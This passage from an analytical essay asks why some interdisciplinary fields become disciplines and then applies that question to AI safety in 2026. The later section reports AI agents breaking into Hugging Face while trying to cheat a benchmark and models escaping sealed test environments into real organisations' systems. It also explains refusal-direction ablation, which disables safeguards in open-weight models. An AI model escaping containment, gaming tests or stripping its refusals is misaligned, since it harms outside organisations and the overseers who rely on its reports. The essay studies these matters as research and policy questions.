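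None of the three conditions is present in both bioinformatics and STS but absent from both nanotechnology and cognitive science. Nanotechnology had a shared instrument and far more public money than STS, yet most of its researchers still apply for jobs as chemists, physicists or engineers. STS formed departments without a shared instrument. Cognitive science had more hybrid positions than STS but has fewer jobs of its own for its size. Common stakes were strong only in bioinformatics, so they cannot explain why STS formed departments.

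Defenders of the shared-instrument condition could not save it by counting the case study as an instrument, because nearly every field would then meet the condition. They could better argue that the instrument must remain too hard for any single group to obtain alone, which the microscopes did not. This would explain why the sequence databases kept biologists and computer scientists together for longer. It would not explain the nanotechnology clean rooms, which are still too expensive for one group, yet their users return to their own departments.

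The conditions might also work only in combination, since bioinformatics had all three, at least in part, and went furthest. But Monte Carlo simulation also had all three, and universities still do not have departments of it. *Boundary Discourse of Crossdisciplinary and Cross‑Sector Research* (Klein, 2022) gives another example, taken from Galison. Nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped that neutronics, the study of how neutrons behave in reactors and weapons, would become an established field, but it did not. Neutronics presumably had expensive reactors, government money and a common problem too.

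### What four cases can rule out

If we force the entries in the table into a yes or a no, the four cases occupy four of the eight possible combinations:

| Shared instrument | Hybrid positions | Common stakes | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Bioinformatics |
| Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | No | No | Nanotechnology |
| No | Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | No | Cognitive science |
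| No | No | Yes | None |
| No | No | No | STS |

Of the three conditions, STS differs from nanotechnology only in lacking an instrument, and from cognitive science only in lacking hybrid positions. Yet STS has done better than either at creating its own jobs. Other differences between the fields probably mattered more, since it is hard to believe that an instrument or hybrid positions make a discipline less likely. We can't tell from these cases what common stakes do on their own, because the only field that had them also had the other two conditions.

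There are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules that predict success or failure for each of the eight combinations of conditions. The four cases are consistent with 16 of them. For each combination without a case, eight of those 16 rules predict success and eight predict failure.

A condition could also match all four outcomes by luck. If it is unrelated to the outcome and equally likely to be present or absent in each case, it will match all four one time in 16. With three independent conditions like this, the chance that at least one matches is 1 − (15/16)³, or about 18%. Also testing four rival explanations on the same cases raises the chance to about 36%, so even a rival that fits perfectly is somewhat suspect.

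The cases are also hand-picked. All four fields became well enough known for people to write about them, and historians rarely write about a trading zone that dissolves after a grant or two. Klein mentions one very old failure, an attempt to join Newtonian mechanics to physiology that disappeared after the eighteenth century. Many recent failures must have gone unrecorded.

In Muehlhauser's interview *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), Frickel, a sociologist, says that case studies alone cannot produce general knowledge and asks for explicit comparisons between disciplines, countries and institutions. He also suspects that new fields appear in waves. Social psychology and criminology took shape in the 1930s, and universities created programmes in women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. STS also got its first journal and society in the 1970s, so its early success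 may be partly due to universities being unusually open to new subjects at the time.

### New fields as social movements

Frickel and his colleague Neil Gross offer an explanation that does not depend on instruments. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005), they compare new fields and schools of thought to social movements. They define a scientific movement as an organised effort to change what researchers study or how they study it, against the expectations of those already in the field. Such a movement is political even if nobody mentions politics, because its success would redistribute posts, money and attention.

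They propose that a movement is more likely to start when prestigious researchers are unhappy with the dominant approach. This fits cognitive science well, since Miller, Chomsky and others were clearly reacting against behaviourism. It also fits the scientists who founded Cornell's STS programme. But the proposition only covers how movements begin, and in cognitive science, eminent founders did not guarantee jobs for their students.

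Bioinformatics and nanotechnology hardly count as movements under this definition, which requires a movement's central practices to be contentious. Some biologists undervalued sequence comparison, but few thought it was mistaken, and better microscopes met no organized opposition. The theory may therefore apply to only two of the four cases.

Frickel and Gross also expect a movement to succeed more often when it has access to resources, which include research money, employment, prestige and rare equipment or data. This list covers two of the three conditions, along with many other things. Nanotechnology is a strong counterexample if resources mainly mean money. The proposition fits the cases better if "resources" mainly means lasting employment, but only because it then nearly restates the test of whether a field has its own jobs.

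The theory's other two propositions are that a movement does better if its members have places to spend time with potential recruits, and if it describes its ideas in terms that matter to the people it wants to persuade. All four fields had such places, so these alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Only a department can offer a career to the newcomers who meet a field's members in a clean room or at a summer workshop.

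Nanotechnology probably had the best framing of the four. Its supporters had memorable pictures and a promise of convergence that appealed to agencies, companies and several disciplines. The framing worked partly because joining required so little. A physicist could join by relabelling a grant, without accepting new standards or training students differently. STS's framing was received much worse during the science wars, yet its departments survived. Good framing seems to bring in money and members, but it may also make a field too vague to agree on a curriculum.

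These cases do not refute the theory, since Frickel and Gross wanted to explain how movements gain prestige and "some level of institutional stability", which is less than becoming a discipline. By that standard, nanotechnology was a success. Muehlhauser describes the four propositions as a starting point, not the result of a comprehensive analysis, and Frickel says that later researchers have mostly added to the theory instead of challenging it. Such additions make a theory harder to test. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) discusses the theory as an example of explanation by social mechanisms, which seems the best way to use it. The propositions describe processes that can help a new field, but not how much of each is enough.

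The cases give less support to Galison's conjecture that a pidgin lasts longer when three or more languages feed into it. Cognitive science drew on six disciplines, but psychology still absorbed much of it. Having many partners may do little to protect a field from absorption if one partner is far bigger than the rest.

### Who controls the jobs

Control of hiring and promotion matches the outcomes better than any of the three conditions. The match is close partly because it is circular, since one of the four tests is whether a field has its own jobs.

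Control of hiring could still help a field pass the other tests. A field can have a journal without it, as STS did for two decades before Cornell created its department, but a core curriculum may depend on it. Cornell's department could design one for its doctoral students because its own staff did the teaching, whereas a cognitive science programme that borrows its courses from six departments has to take what they offer.

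Controlling a few jobs is also not enough, because according to Abbott a discipline needs many departments that hire one another's graduates. A university has little reason to open one of the first departments, because there is not yet a labour market for it to join.

Some universities open departments anyway. Cornell and San Diego both had NSF training grants for science studies, but only Cornell created a department. This suggests that outside money is not enough without an ally inside the university who can create posts, although the two universities may have differed in many other ways.

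### Demand from outside, and the case of genetic toxicology

Another possible cause is that employers outside the host disciplines wanted trained people. In bioinformatics, genome centres, drug companies and hospitals all needed people who could handle sequence data. Companies also wanted people who could work at the nanometre scale, but they could usually hire a chemist or an engineer. Few employers advertise for a cognitive scientist or an STS researcher by name. Demand from employers helps to explain why bioinformatics degrees spread, but STS again got departments without much of it.

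Genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals damage genes, is a useful fifth case because regulators created much of the demand. Frickel tells its history in *Chemical Consequences* (2004). Geneticists had known since the 1940s that some chemicals cause mutations, but manufacturers did not routinely test for this. In 1969 Alexander Hollaender, who had directed the biology division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, founded the Environmental Mutagen Society with other geneticists. They worried that pesticides, drugs and food additives might be causing mutations that people would pass on to their children.

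Four years later the biochemist Bruce Ames and his colleagues at Berkeley published a cheap test. It uses bacteria that cannot grow without the amino acid histidine because one of their genes is broken. A technician spreads them on a plate with almost no histidine and adds the suspect chemical, along with rat liver extract, because the liver turns some harmless chemicals into harmful ones. Bacteria can form colonies only if a new mutation repairs the gene. If 20 colonies appear on an untreated plate and 200 on the treated one, the chemical is probably causing mutations.

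The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 listed mutations as one of the effects the Environmental Protection Agency could require tests for. Regulators of drugs and pesticides also came to expect mutation tests, so companies and contract laboratories needed people to run and interpret them. The society started its own journal, *Environmental Mutagenesis*, in 1979.

On the four tests, genetic toxicology resembles bioinformatics in some ways and nanotechnology in others. It has its own journals and meetings, and many lasting jobs outside universities. But it has hardly any departments, and most people enter it with degrees in toxicology, genetics or a related subject. Its members share a standard set of laboratory tests but no standard curriculum. Frickel calls it an interdiscipline, a field that exists between disciplines and isn't meant to replace them.

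Demand from regulators therefore seems able to create work for a field without giving it much of a place in universities. A company needs the test result, whichever department trained the toxicologist. Routine testing can also become a service role, since the regulator chooses the questions and the company owns the data.

The society existed before both Ames's test and the Act, so neither can have caused it. Its members had also been arguing publicly that chemicals should be tested, so they helped create the demand for testing that later gave them jobs. This supports Frickel and Gross's theory, which emphasises what a field's members do, more than an account in which the field simply responds to employers. The order of events is also weak evidence against a shared instrument being a starting condition, because the geneticists organised before they had their most useful test.

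### Host disciplines that reward the same work

The last rival explanation is that people stay in their host disciplines when those disciplines already reward the work they want to do. Chemists who made nanoparticles, psychologists who modelled memory and AI researchers who left cognitive science could all build careers in existing disciplines, so none of them needed a new one.

Bioinformaticians and STS researchers had a stronger reason to want a discipline of their own, because their hosts were often unwilling to reward or appoint them. This explanation matches all four outcomes, including the two that are hardest to explain by a shared instrument. Nanotechnology dissolved because its hosts rewarded its researchers, whereas STS survived partly because its researchers often went without such rewards.

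Neglect cannot be enough, however. A group that no host rewards may end up in a service role or leave research. Another employer has to offer its members lasting posts, as NCBI and the EBI did for bioinformatics and a few sympathetic universities did for STS. The best explanation the cases allow is therefore that hosts undervalue the work and another employer can pay for it without their approval. Genetic toxicology roughly fits too. University geneticists had little reason to reward routine testing, and companies and agencies did the hiring.

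We made this explanation to fit cases whose outcomes we already knew, and about one time in three, a set of seven irrelevant explanations would include one that fit equally well. A prediction would test it better. If biology departments begin to give bioinformaticians full credit for their work, bioinformatics should become less separate from biology, even as bioinformaticians become better off.

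### Collaboration networks in larger samples

Studies of publications can cover far more people than case histories can. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, followed eight fields from their beginnings and recorded who had written papers with whom. In most of them, the number of links between co-authors grew as a power of the number of authors:

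*L* = *A N*^α

Here *N* is the number of people who have published in the field, *L* is the number of pairs who have written a paper together, and *A* is a constant. If α is 1, *L* grows in proportion to *N*. If α is above 1, the average author gets more co-authors as the field grows.

Suppose a field has 1,000 authors and 2,000 links. Each link connects two people, so the average author has four co-authors. If α is 1.2 and the number of authors doubles, the number of links grows by a factor of 2^1.2, or about 2.3, to roughly 4,600. The average author now has 4.6 co-authors, an increase of 15%. If α were 1, there would be 4,000 links and the average would stay at four.

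The eight exponents appear in *The dynamics of scientific discovery* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2008), a report on the same research. The figures for nanotechnology and sustainability science come from *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015). The last column is calculated from α.

| Field | Authors | α | Change in co-authors per author when the field doubles |
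|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 | +30% |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Nanotechnology | 333,990 | 1.36 | +28% |
| Sustainability science | 36,984 | 1.27 | +21% |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 | +16% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 | +13% |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 | +9% |
| H5N1 influenza | 1,281 | 1.05 | +4% |
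| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 | −1% |

As links accumulate, a field can change quite suddenly from many separate groups to one large network. If six researchers work in three pairs, the largest connected group contains a third of them. Two new coauthorships, one between the first and second pairs and one between the second and third, would connect all six. Bettencourt and Kaiser found this kind of transition in every field they studied except cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in simple apparatus at around room temperature. Near the transition, the fields' networks resembled chains of tight clusters, with only a few people connecting each cluster to the next.

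The researchers think that shared concepts and techniques cause the links to multiply. Their most persuasive example is quantum computing, which grew slightly before the mid-1990s without becoming more connected. Its links began to multiply after researchers found algorithms that a quantum computer could run. Cold fusion researchers had a common goal, and public alarm drove research on H5N1 influenza, but neither field became much more connected as it grew. These cases support a broad version of the shared instrument condition and count against the idea that an important problem is enough to unite a field. The evidence on stakes is thin because it comes from only two fields, and the effect that cold fusion researchers studied may not exist.

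Nanotechnology makes it hard to use these networks to identify disciplines. It has the same exponent as string theory and went through the same transition, even though most of its researchers never left their host disciplines. String theory is not a discipline either, because physics departments hire string theorists. Bettencourt and Kaiser call a rising density of links necessary but "possibly not a sufficient condition" for a successful field, and they note that the network of all American patents can go through a similar transition without being a field.

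*Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity* (2018) repeated the test on more than 189,000 articles, sorted by topic into fields of different sizes. The same transition appeared in many of these fields, and a separate collection of articles confirmed it. This makes the pattern much more credible but less useful here. If almost every field goes through the transition, it cannot distinguish the fields that become disciplines from those that do not.

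The measurements have problems too. The 2008 report identified authors by surname and first initial, which can merge different people and create links that never existed. The 2015 paper lists only 4,190 authors for carbon nanotubes up to 2011, while the earlier report lists 25,464 up to 2005, yet both give the same exponent. Co-authorship would also be a poor guide to STS, whose most influential works are mostly books, many by one person. A low density of links there might reflect how historians write rather than how much they read each other.

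Bettencourt and Kaiser offer a preliminary explanation for the pattern, based on how researchers change jobs. Young researchers usually move to a new institution every few years as postdocs and keep working with their old collaborators. Postdoctoral posts last about a third longer in biomedicine than in physics, so people circulate more slowly, which could explain the lower exponents of the biomedical fields. If this is right, temporary posts can connect a field effectively without giving it any permanent ones. The Sloan fellowships did roughly this for cognitive science.

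### Nine research groups that worked well

Publication data also cannot show why people agree to collaborate. *Shared Cognitive–Emotional–Interactional Platforms* (Boix Mansilla, Lamont and Sato, 2015) is a study of nine research networks with members from the social, natural and computational sciences. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the MacArthur Foundation and the Santa Fe Institute funded the networks, whose subjects ranged from juvenile crime to the chemical origins of life. An earlier version of the study, *Successful Interdisciplinary Collaborations* (Boix Mansilla, Lamont and Sato, 2012), reports that each network had eight to fifteen members from at least three disciplines. The researchers gave the members questionnaires, interviewed some of them, and watched several meetings.

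Of the 57 people whose answers were counted, 38 said that a sign of success was learning from other disciplines in a way that changed their own work. Half mentioned collective intellectual excitement. Asked what had made success possible, more than half named a clear common mission and a need for one another's expertise, which is close to common stakes. Members also stressed trust and respect, and one compared the collaboration to a marriage, in which partners are sometimes wonderful and sometimes infuriating.

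Boix Mansilla and colleagues argue that these emotional and social aspects are part of how people come to understand each other, and that Galison's account of trading zones leaves them out. This is a fair criticism, since two groups can have a good pidgin and stop using it because they dislike each other. But trust does little to explain the four historical cases, because nobody measured it and it seems unlikely that nanotechnologists trusted one another less than STS researchers did.

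Only 14 of the 57 mentioned investment in people as a reason for success, and 10 mentioned investment in projects, while 23 mentioned time together in meetings. Funded positions, including hybrid ones, may still matter a great deal, because the researchers suspect that members took the institutional conditions for granted. Most of these people presumably already had secure jobs at their universities, so they could spend a few days several times a year on something their own department might not reward.

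A more serious limitation of the study is that funders already regarded all nine networks as successful, so there are no failures to compare them with. Members of a failed network might also have reported trust, excitement and a clear mission. The Canadian institute, one of the three funders, also paid for the research, although this does not make the interviews wrong.

Members preferred to define their topic in "optimally ambiguous" terms, loose enough for everyone to attach their own research to it. This is sensible when a dozen established professors meet a few times a year, but much less helpful for a student who needs to know which courses to take. This finding may help explain why good collaborations often do not become disciplines.

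### The verdict on each condition

A shared instrument is neither necessary nor sufficient for a new discipline. STS created departments without one, and nanotechnology dispersed despite having one. A shared instrument does seem to help a trading zone start, and last as long as each group needs the others. Cognitive science weakened as a trading zone when psychologists learned to program, and nanotechnology weakened when biologists could buy a microscope. The network studies fit this more modest claim, because shared techniques appear to connect researchers whether or not their field gets its own departments.

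How useful hybrid positions are depends on how long they last and who judges the people in them. Temporary fellowships brought people into both bioinformatics and cognitive science, but people outside those fields still controlled the permanent posts. Hybrid positions therefore seem to help build a trading zone but not to be enough to turn it into a discipline. They may not be necessary either, since Cornell's STS researchers got a department after a joint appointment had failed. A funder who wants a discipline would probably do better to pay for a few lasting posts that the field's own researchers can fill than for many short fellowships.

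Common stakes are the hardest condition to judge, because bioinformatics is the only one of the four cases where they were strong. STS got departments without them, while Monte Carlo got none despite having strong stakes, an instrument and money. Common stakes probably still help, as members of the nine research networks believed. But they last only while the groups need each other to solve the problem, and even then a host discipline may be able to hire the people who solve it.

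## AI safety's shared tools, jobs and stakes in 2026

AI safety brings together machine learning researchers, computer security specialists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. Machine learning researchers want training methods that make a model behave as its developers intend. Security specialists want to know what an attacker, or the model itself, could break into. Philosophers ask whose values a model should follow and what it would mean for a model to have aims of its own. Lawyers need duties that a court can enforce. Social scientists study how AI affects people and how AI companies make decisions.

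By late 2026 these groups had shared tools, some hybrid positions and a common problem, so AI safety met all three conditions at least partly. Of the four historical cases, only bioinformatics also did so, and it still did not become a full discipline. AI safety differs from bioinformatics in that a few companies control the strongest models, pay many of the researchers, and ran the AI systems that caused the year's most serious incidents. This difference affects all three conditions.

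### Models that anyone can download

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, retrain it and examine its internal computations. Users of a closed model can only send it requests and read the replies.

Looking inside can be fairly simple. As a language model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues recorded activations for harmful requests, which chat models usually refuse, and for harmless ones. They subtracted the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and scaled the result to length 1. This gave them a direction *r* that seemed to represent refusal, and they removed it from every activation *h*:

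*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *r*) *r*

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If *h* is (2, 1) and *r* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *r* = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from *h* leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *r*. When the researchers removed this component from the activations of 13 open-weight models, the models mostly stopped refusing.

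A machine learning researcher can take this as a finding about how models represent refusal, while a security specialist may see an easy way to disable a safeguard. A lawyer might ask whether a company that releases weights is responsible for what people do with them. All three can still discuss the same experiment, as the users of Monte Carlo methods could.

The groups also share evaluation software. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released an open-source tool called Petri. In Petri, one AI model plays the people and software that the tested model deals with over several turns, and another grades the transcript. Users describe the scenarios in ordinary language, so a philosopher can write one without knowing how to program.

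These tools spread easily but do little to make the groups depend on one another. A university could not afford to train a large model from scratch, but any department can download one without help from a lawyer or a security specialist. In that respect, open-weight models resemble the microscopes that biologists could buy by the mid-1990s.

The best open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability averaged 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

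The lag can also be longer in particular areas than a general index shows. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Yet this model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Outsiders can therefore study some dangerous abilities in models they control, but they cannot download a company's unreleased models or training records, which they may need to find out why a particular system misbehaved.

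### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. By mid-October, six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and investigates their risks, had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They did not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

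OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, lists four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will examine. The two companies' arrangements overlap only at METR:

| Company | Evaluator | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
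| Anthropic | SecureBio | Review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report |
| Anthropic | Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture | Test models, including with deliberate attacks |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Analyse models during training |
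| OpenAI | METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run |
| OpenAI | Transluce | Look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests |

Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. SecureBio, by contrast, needs approval before it publishes. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But evaluators may need the same information to judge how dangerous a model is.

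This kind of access does produce findings. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and had found several new vulnerabilities. An outsider with a downloaded model could not have found them, because they were in Anthropic's own systems.

Six people may not be enough. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its scheme to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, who works for a security company, objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, who follow procedures established over decades. He expected six people to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's documents.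 The comparison is also weak because a bank has no power to choose its examiners or dismiss them.

OpenAI's scheme has drawn more criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers said the scheme fell well short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but agreed that the evaluators had not received employee-level access.

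Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. If Balesni is right that his former colleagues are now afraid to speak, evaluators will find it harder to understand what they have access to.

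Anyone could use GenBank, but the strongest AI models are a shared instrument only for the few organisations to which a company grants access, and only for as long as the company allows it.

### Who does the work and who pays

Estimates of the AI safety workforce depend heavily on who is counted. One estimate is about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance and other non-technical work. The same estimator's figure for 2022 was about 400, which implies growth of around 40% a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites a figure of fewer than 200 from the film *The AI Doc*.

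Publications suggest that many more people contribute part of their time. Two of the three main machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, together accepted about 1,000 safety papers in 2026. If each paper had four authors and each author wrote two papers, about 2,000 people would have written them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of 954 were, or 16%. Most of the growth has therefore come from people outside the specialised organisations, many of whom presumably have ordinary machine learning jobs.

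Several kinds of hybrid position exist, but many are short-term. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, ran a ten-week fellowship in autumn 2026 that covered alignment, security and governance, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur. Anthropic also has a fellowship programme. Both resemble the Sloan fellowships in cognitive science, except that Anthropic, unlike the Sloan Foundation, builds the kind of system its fellows study.

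Governments fund some longer-term posts. The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute in 2023, and by 2025 it had more than a hundred technical staff. The institute also leads the Alignment Project, which funds researchers in several countries. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will receive up to $165,000 a year through it. CIFAR, a Canadian institute, also funded some of the nine successful research networks that Boix Mansilla and colleagues studied. A grant of this size can support a small team, but the professor who leads it still answers to a host department.

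Some senior researchers hold two posts. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is a professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto and works on OpenAI's safety team. Benjamin Van Roy is a professor at Stanford and leads a team at Google DeepMind. Such people can bring ideas between the two sides, but they established their reputations in a host discipline first, so they risk much less than a doctoral student who divides five years between two fields.

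Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes from one funder. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 of the safety papers at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019. The next largest philanthropic funder appears in ten. These counts exclude company salaries and public grants, and they don't measure how much each funder gave. Still, if one foundation changed its priorities, it could affect a large part of the field, as NSF did when it stopped funding the two centres on nanotechnology and society.

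The companies are becoming even more important funders. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, and Anthropic will pay directly for Accenture's evaluations. The two already run a business group together. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a laboratory from inside while doing other significant business with it. METR and other nonprofits can avoid this conflict by raising their own money, but then they depend more on the foundations.

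AI safety has nevertheless developed something like the labour market that Abbott thought a discipline needs, though mostly outside universities. Geoffrey Irving has worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, DeepMind and the UK institute, and is now chief scientist of a nonprofit called Resolution. Paul Christiano went from OpenAI to a nonprofit he founded, and also served as head of AI safety at the equivalent American institute. In each job, people who knew the field could judge their work. AI safety therefore partly meets the test of having its own jobs, and meets it better than cognitive science does.

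AI safety jobs are less secure than jobs in a university department. OpenAI announced a large team for aligning very capable AI in July 2023 and dissolved it the following May. Universities rarely close a department within a year of opening it.

### Break-ins as a common problem

Until 2026, the groups in AI safety could reasonably disagree about whether they were working on the same problem. Then OpenAI's agents, AI systems that can act on a computer, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Tom's Guide, they were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from test environments meant to be sealed off, and had entered real organisations' systems. ITPro reported that California later sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general claimed the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents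 showing a loss of control.

These events raised questions for every group. Machine learning researchers had to find out what in the training had made such behaviour likely. Security specialists had to work out how the agents escaped, and lawyers had to decide who was liable when no employee had ordered an attack. Social scientists had a reason to study how the companies weigh safety against speed, since California's complaint is partly about OpenAI's internal culture. Philosophers could ask whether the agents intended to break in, which may matter to a court.

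The groups also seem to need one another's knowledge. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its models' behaviour, and said its pre-release tests had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added new tests, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the systems the model is allowed to use. A well-behaved model should give up, while a badly behaved one may look for a solution in other systems. Designing such a test takes someone who knows how real intrusions work and someone who knows how training affects a model.

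By this measure, AI safety has stronger common stakes than cognitive science, nanotechnology or STS had. But the incidents came too late to explain the field's existing organisations. The incidents may also unite the groups only until someone fixes the immediate problem, because the groups do not agree on what would count as a fix.

A security specialist may be satisfied if the test environment contains a model that repeatedly tries to escape. An alignment researcher would consider the attempt itself a failure, because a more capable model might succeed. They therefore disagree about what to work on. If the security specialists are right, companies can use systems they do not fully trust as long as they contain them well, whereas the alignment researchers' view implies that containment gains time but does little to solve the underlying problem.

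The companies and the evaluators disagree about secrecy, and lawsuits could make this worse. Researchers learn most from an incident when the company publishes its logs and admits its mistakes. A company facing a lawsuit has good reason to publish less. Lawyers may obtain the documents anyway, but they would use them to establish who was responsible, not to find out how to train the next model.

Philosophers and social scientists have the weakest position in this exchange. A company can repair a test environment without them, just as nanotechnology laboratories could carry on without ethicists. Philosophers and social scientists matter more when a company has to decide how much risk other people should bear, but these incidents have not forced any company to include them in that decision.

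### Conference papers and a new journal

Machine learning conferences now publish many AI safety papers. These made up 0.3% of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure excludes NeurIPS. The percentages come from a language model that classified nearly 56,000 papers by title and abstract. The line between safety and neighbouring topics such as fairness is hard to draw, but where it is drawn is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

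The topics are uneven:

| Topic | Safety papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Resistance to adversarial inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming (deliberate attacks to find weaknesses) | 286 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 |
| Policy and governance | 26 |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrusted AI can do) | 9 |
| All safety papers, including other topics | 2,328 |

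The four largest topics account for 73% of the papers, and all of them suit people who already do machine learning. Lawyers and policy researchers publish elsewhere, so the low number for governance is a poor measure of how much they write. These conferences have also published very little on control, which is more significant because control is a technical subject and deals with exactly the sort of system that broke into Hugging Face.

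The historical cases best fit the explanation that a group is more likely to form a discipline when its host fields do not reward its work. Machine learning already rewards interpretability and alignment training, so people in these areas can build a career without leaving the field. This part of AI safety looks more like nanotechnology than STS. Researchers who study control, governance or the philosophy of agency have more to gain from having their own institutions.

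Some of those institutions are new, such as the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. AAAI, whose founding may have drawn computer scientists away from cognitive science, had a separate timetable for alignment papers at its 2026 conference. A separate track lets specialists referee the work, but the conference still belongs to the host discipline.

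The Alignment Journal began inviting selected papers in 2026 and planned to open submissions to everyone that October. Its eight senior editors, who include academics and researchers at independent institutes, have full authority over what it accepts. They want results that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared, such as a theorem or a carefully analysed protocol. They will normally reject a new benchmark, or an evaluation of one model's abilities, unless it also advances theory.

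These are clearly the field's own standards, because most machine learning conferences would welcome the benchmark. But the journal covers only part of AI safety. Its scope includes decision theory, moral philosophy and learning theory, but it is unlikely at first to review papers on governance, security engineering or cognitive science. It also depends on philanthropic money for its first year. AI safety therefore passes the test of having its own journals and conferences less securely than the four historical cases did, although there are plenty of places to publish the work.

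### Degrees in other subjects

People usually enter technical AI safety with a degree in computer science, mathematics or a related subject. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley has supervised doctoral students since 2016, but they earn their degrees in existing departments. Lawyers and philosophers who work on AI safety also qualify in their own disciplines.

Britain has gone some way towards dedicated doctoral training. King's College London and Imperial College London have run a publicly funded centre for Safe and Trusted AI since 2019, and the University of York opened one for safe AI systems in 2024. York's centre includes law, philosophy and sociology as well as computing, so its studentships are better examples of hybrid positions than a ten-week fellowship. These programmes have safety in their names and can train people together, but a student's examiners and future employers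 may still come from a host discipline. Judged by whether it has its own degrees, AI safety is roughly where nanotechnology was in the early 2000s.

Much of the teaching takes place outside degree programmes. The nonprofit BlueDot Impact runs introductory courses online, with separate courses for technical work and governance. ARENA, a training programme in London, teaches people to build language models, examine their activations and design evaluations. In 2024 Dan Hendrycks published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which also covers safety engineering, complex systems and game theory.

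These courses overlap, since most newcomers learn why a model might pursue a goal its developers did not intend and how researchers try to detect it. But someone could finish ARENA without learning any law, and a governance student does not need to work with a model's weights. AI safety partly meets the core curriculum criterion if we count only its technical side, but it does not meet it across all five groups. A single syllabus for all five would probably teach each group too little to be useful.

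### Audit laws and the demand for auditors

Laws could create jobs that companies cannot abolish when their priorities change. California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors, and Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from 2028. The Illinois law should create more jobs because it obliges somebody to pay for audits, while a registry mainly identifies who does them.

Neither can have caused METR, the government institutes or the fellowships, which all came first. The current embedded evaluators are also more a result of political pressure than of legislation. OpenAI said its programme supported its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed voluntarily in September 2026.

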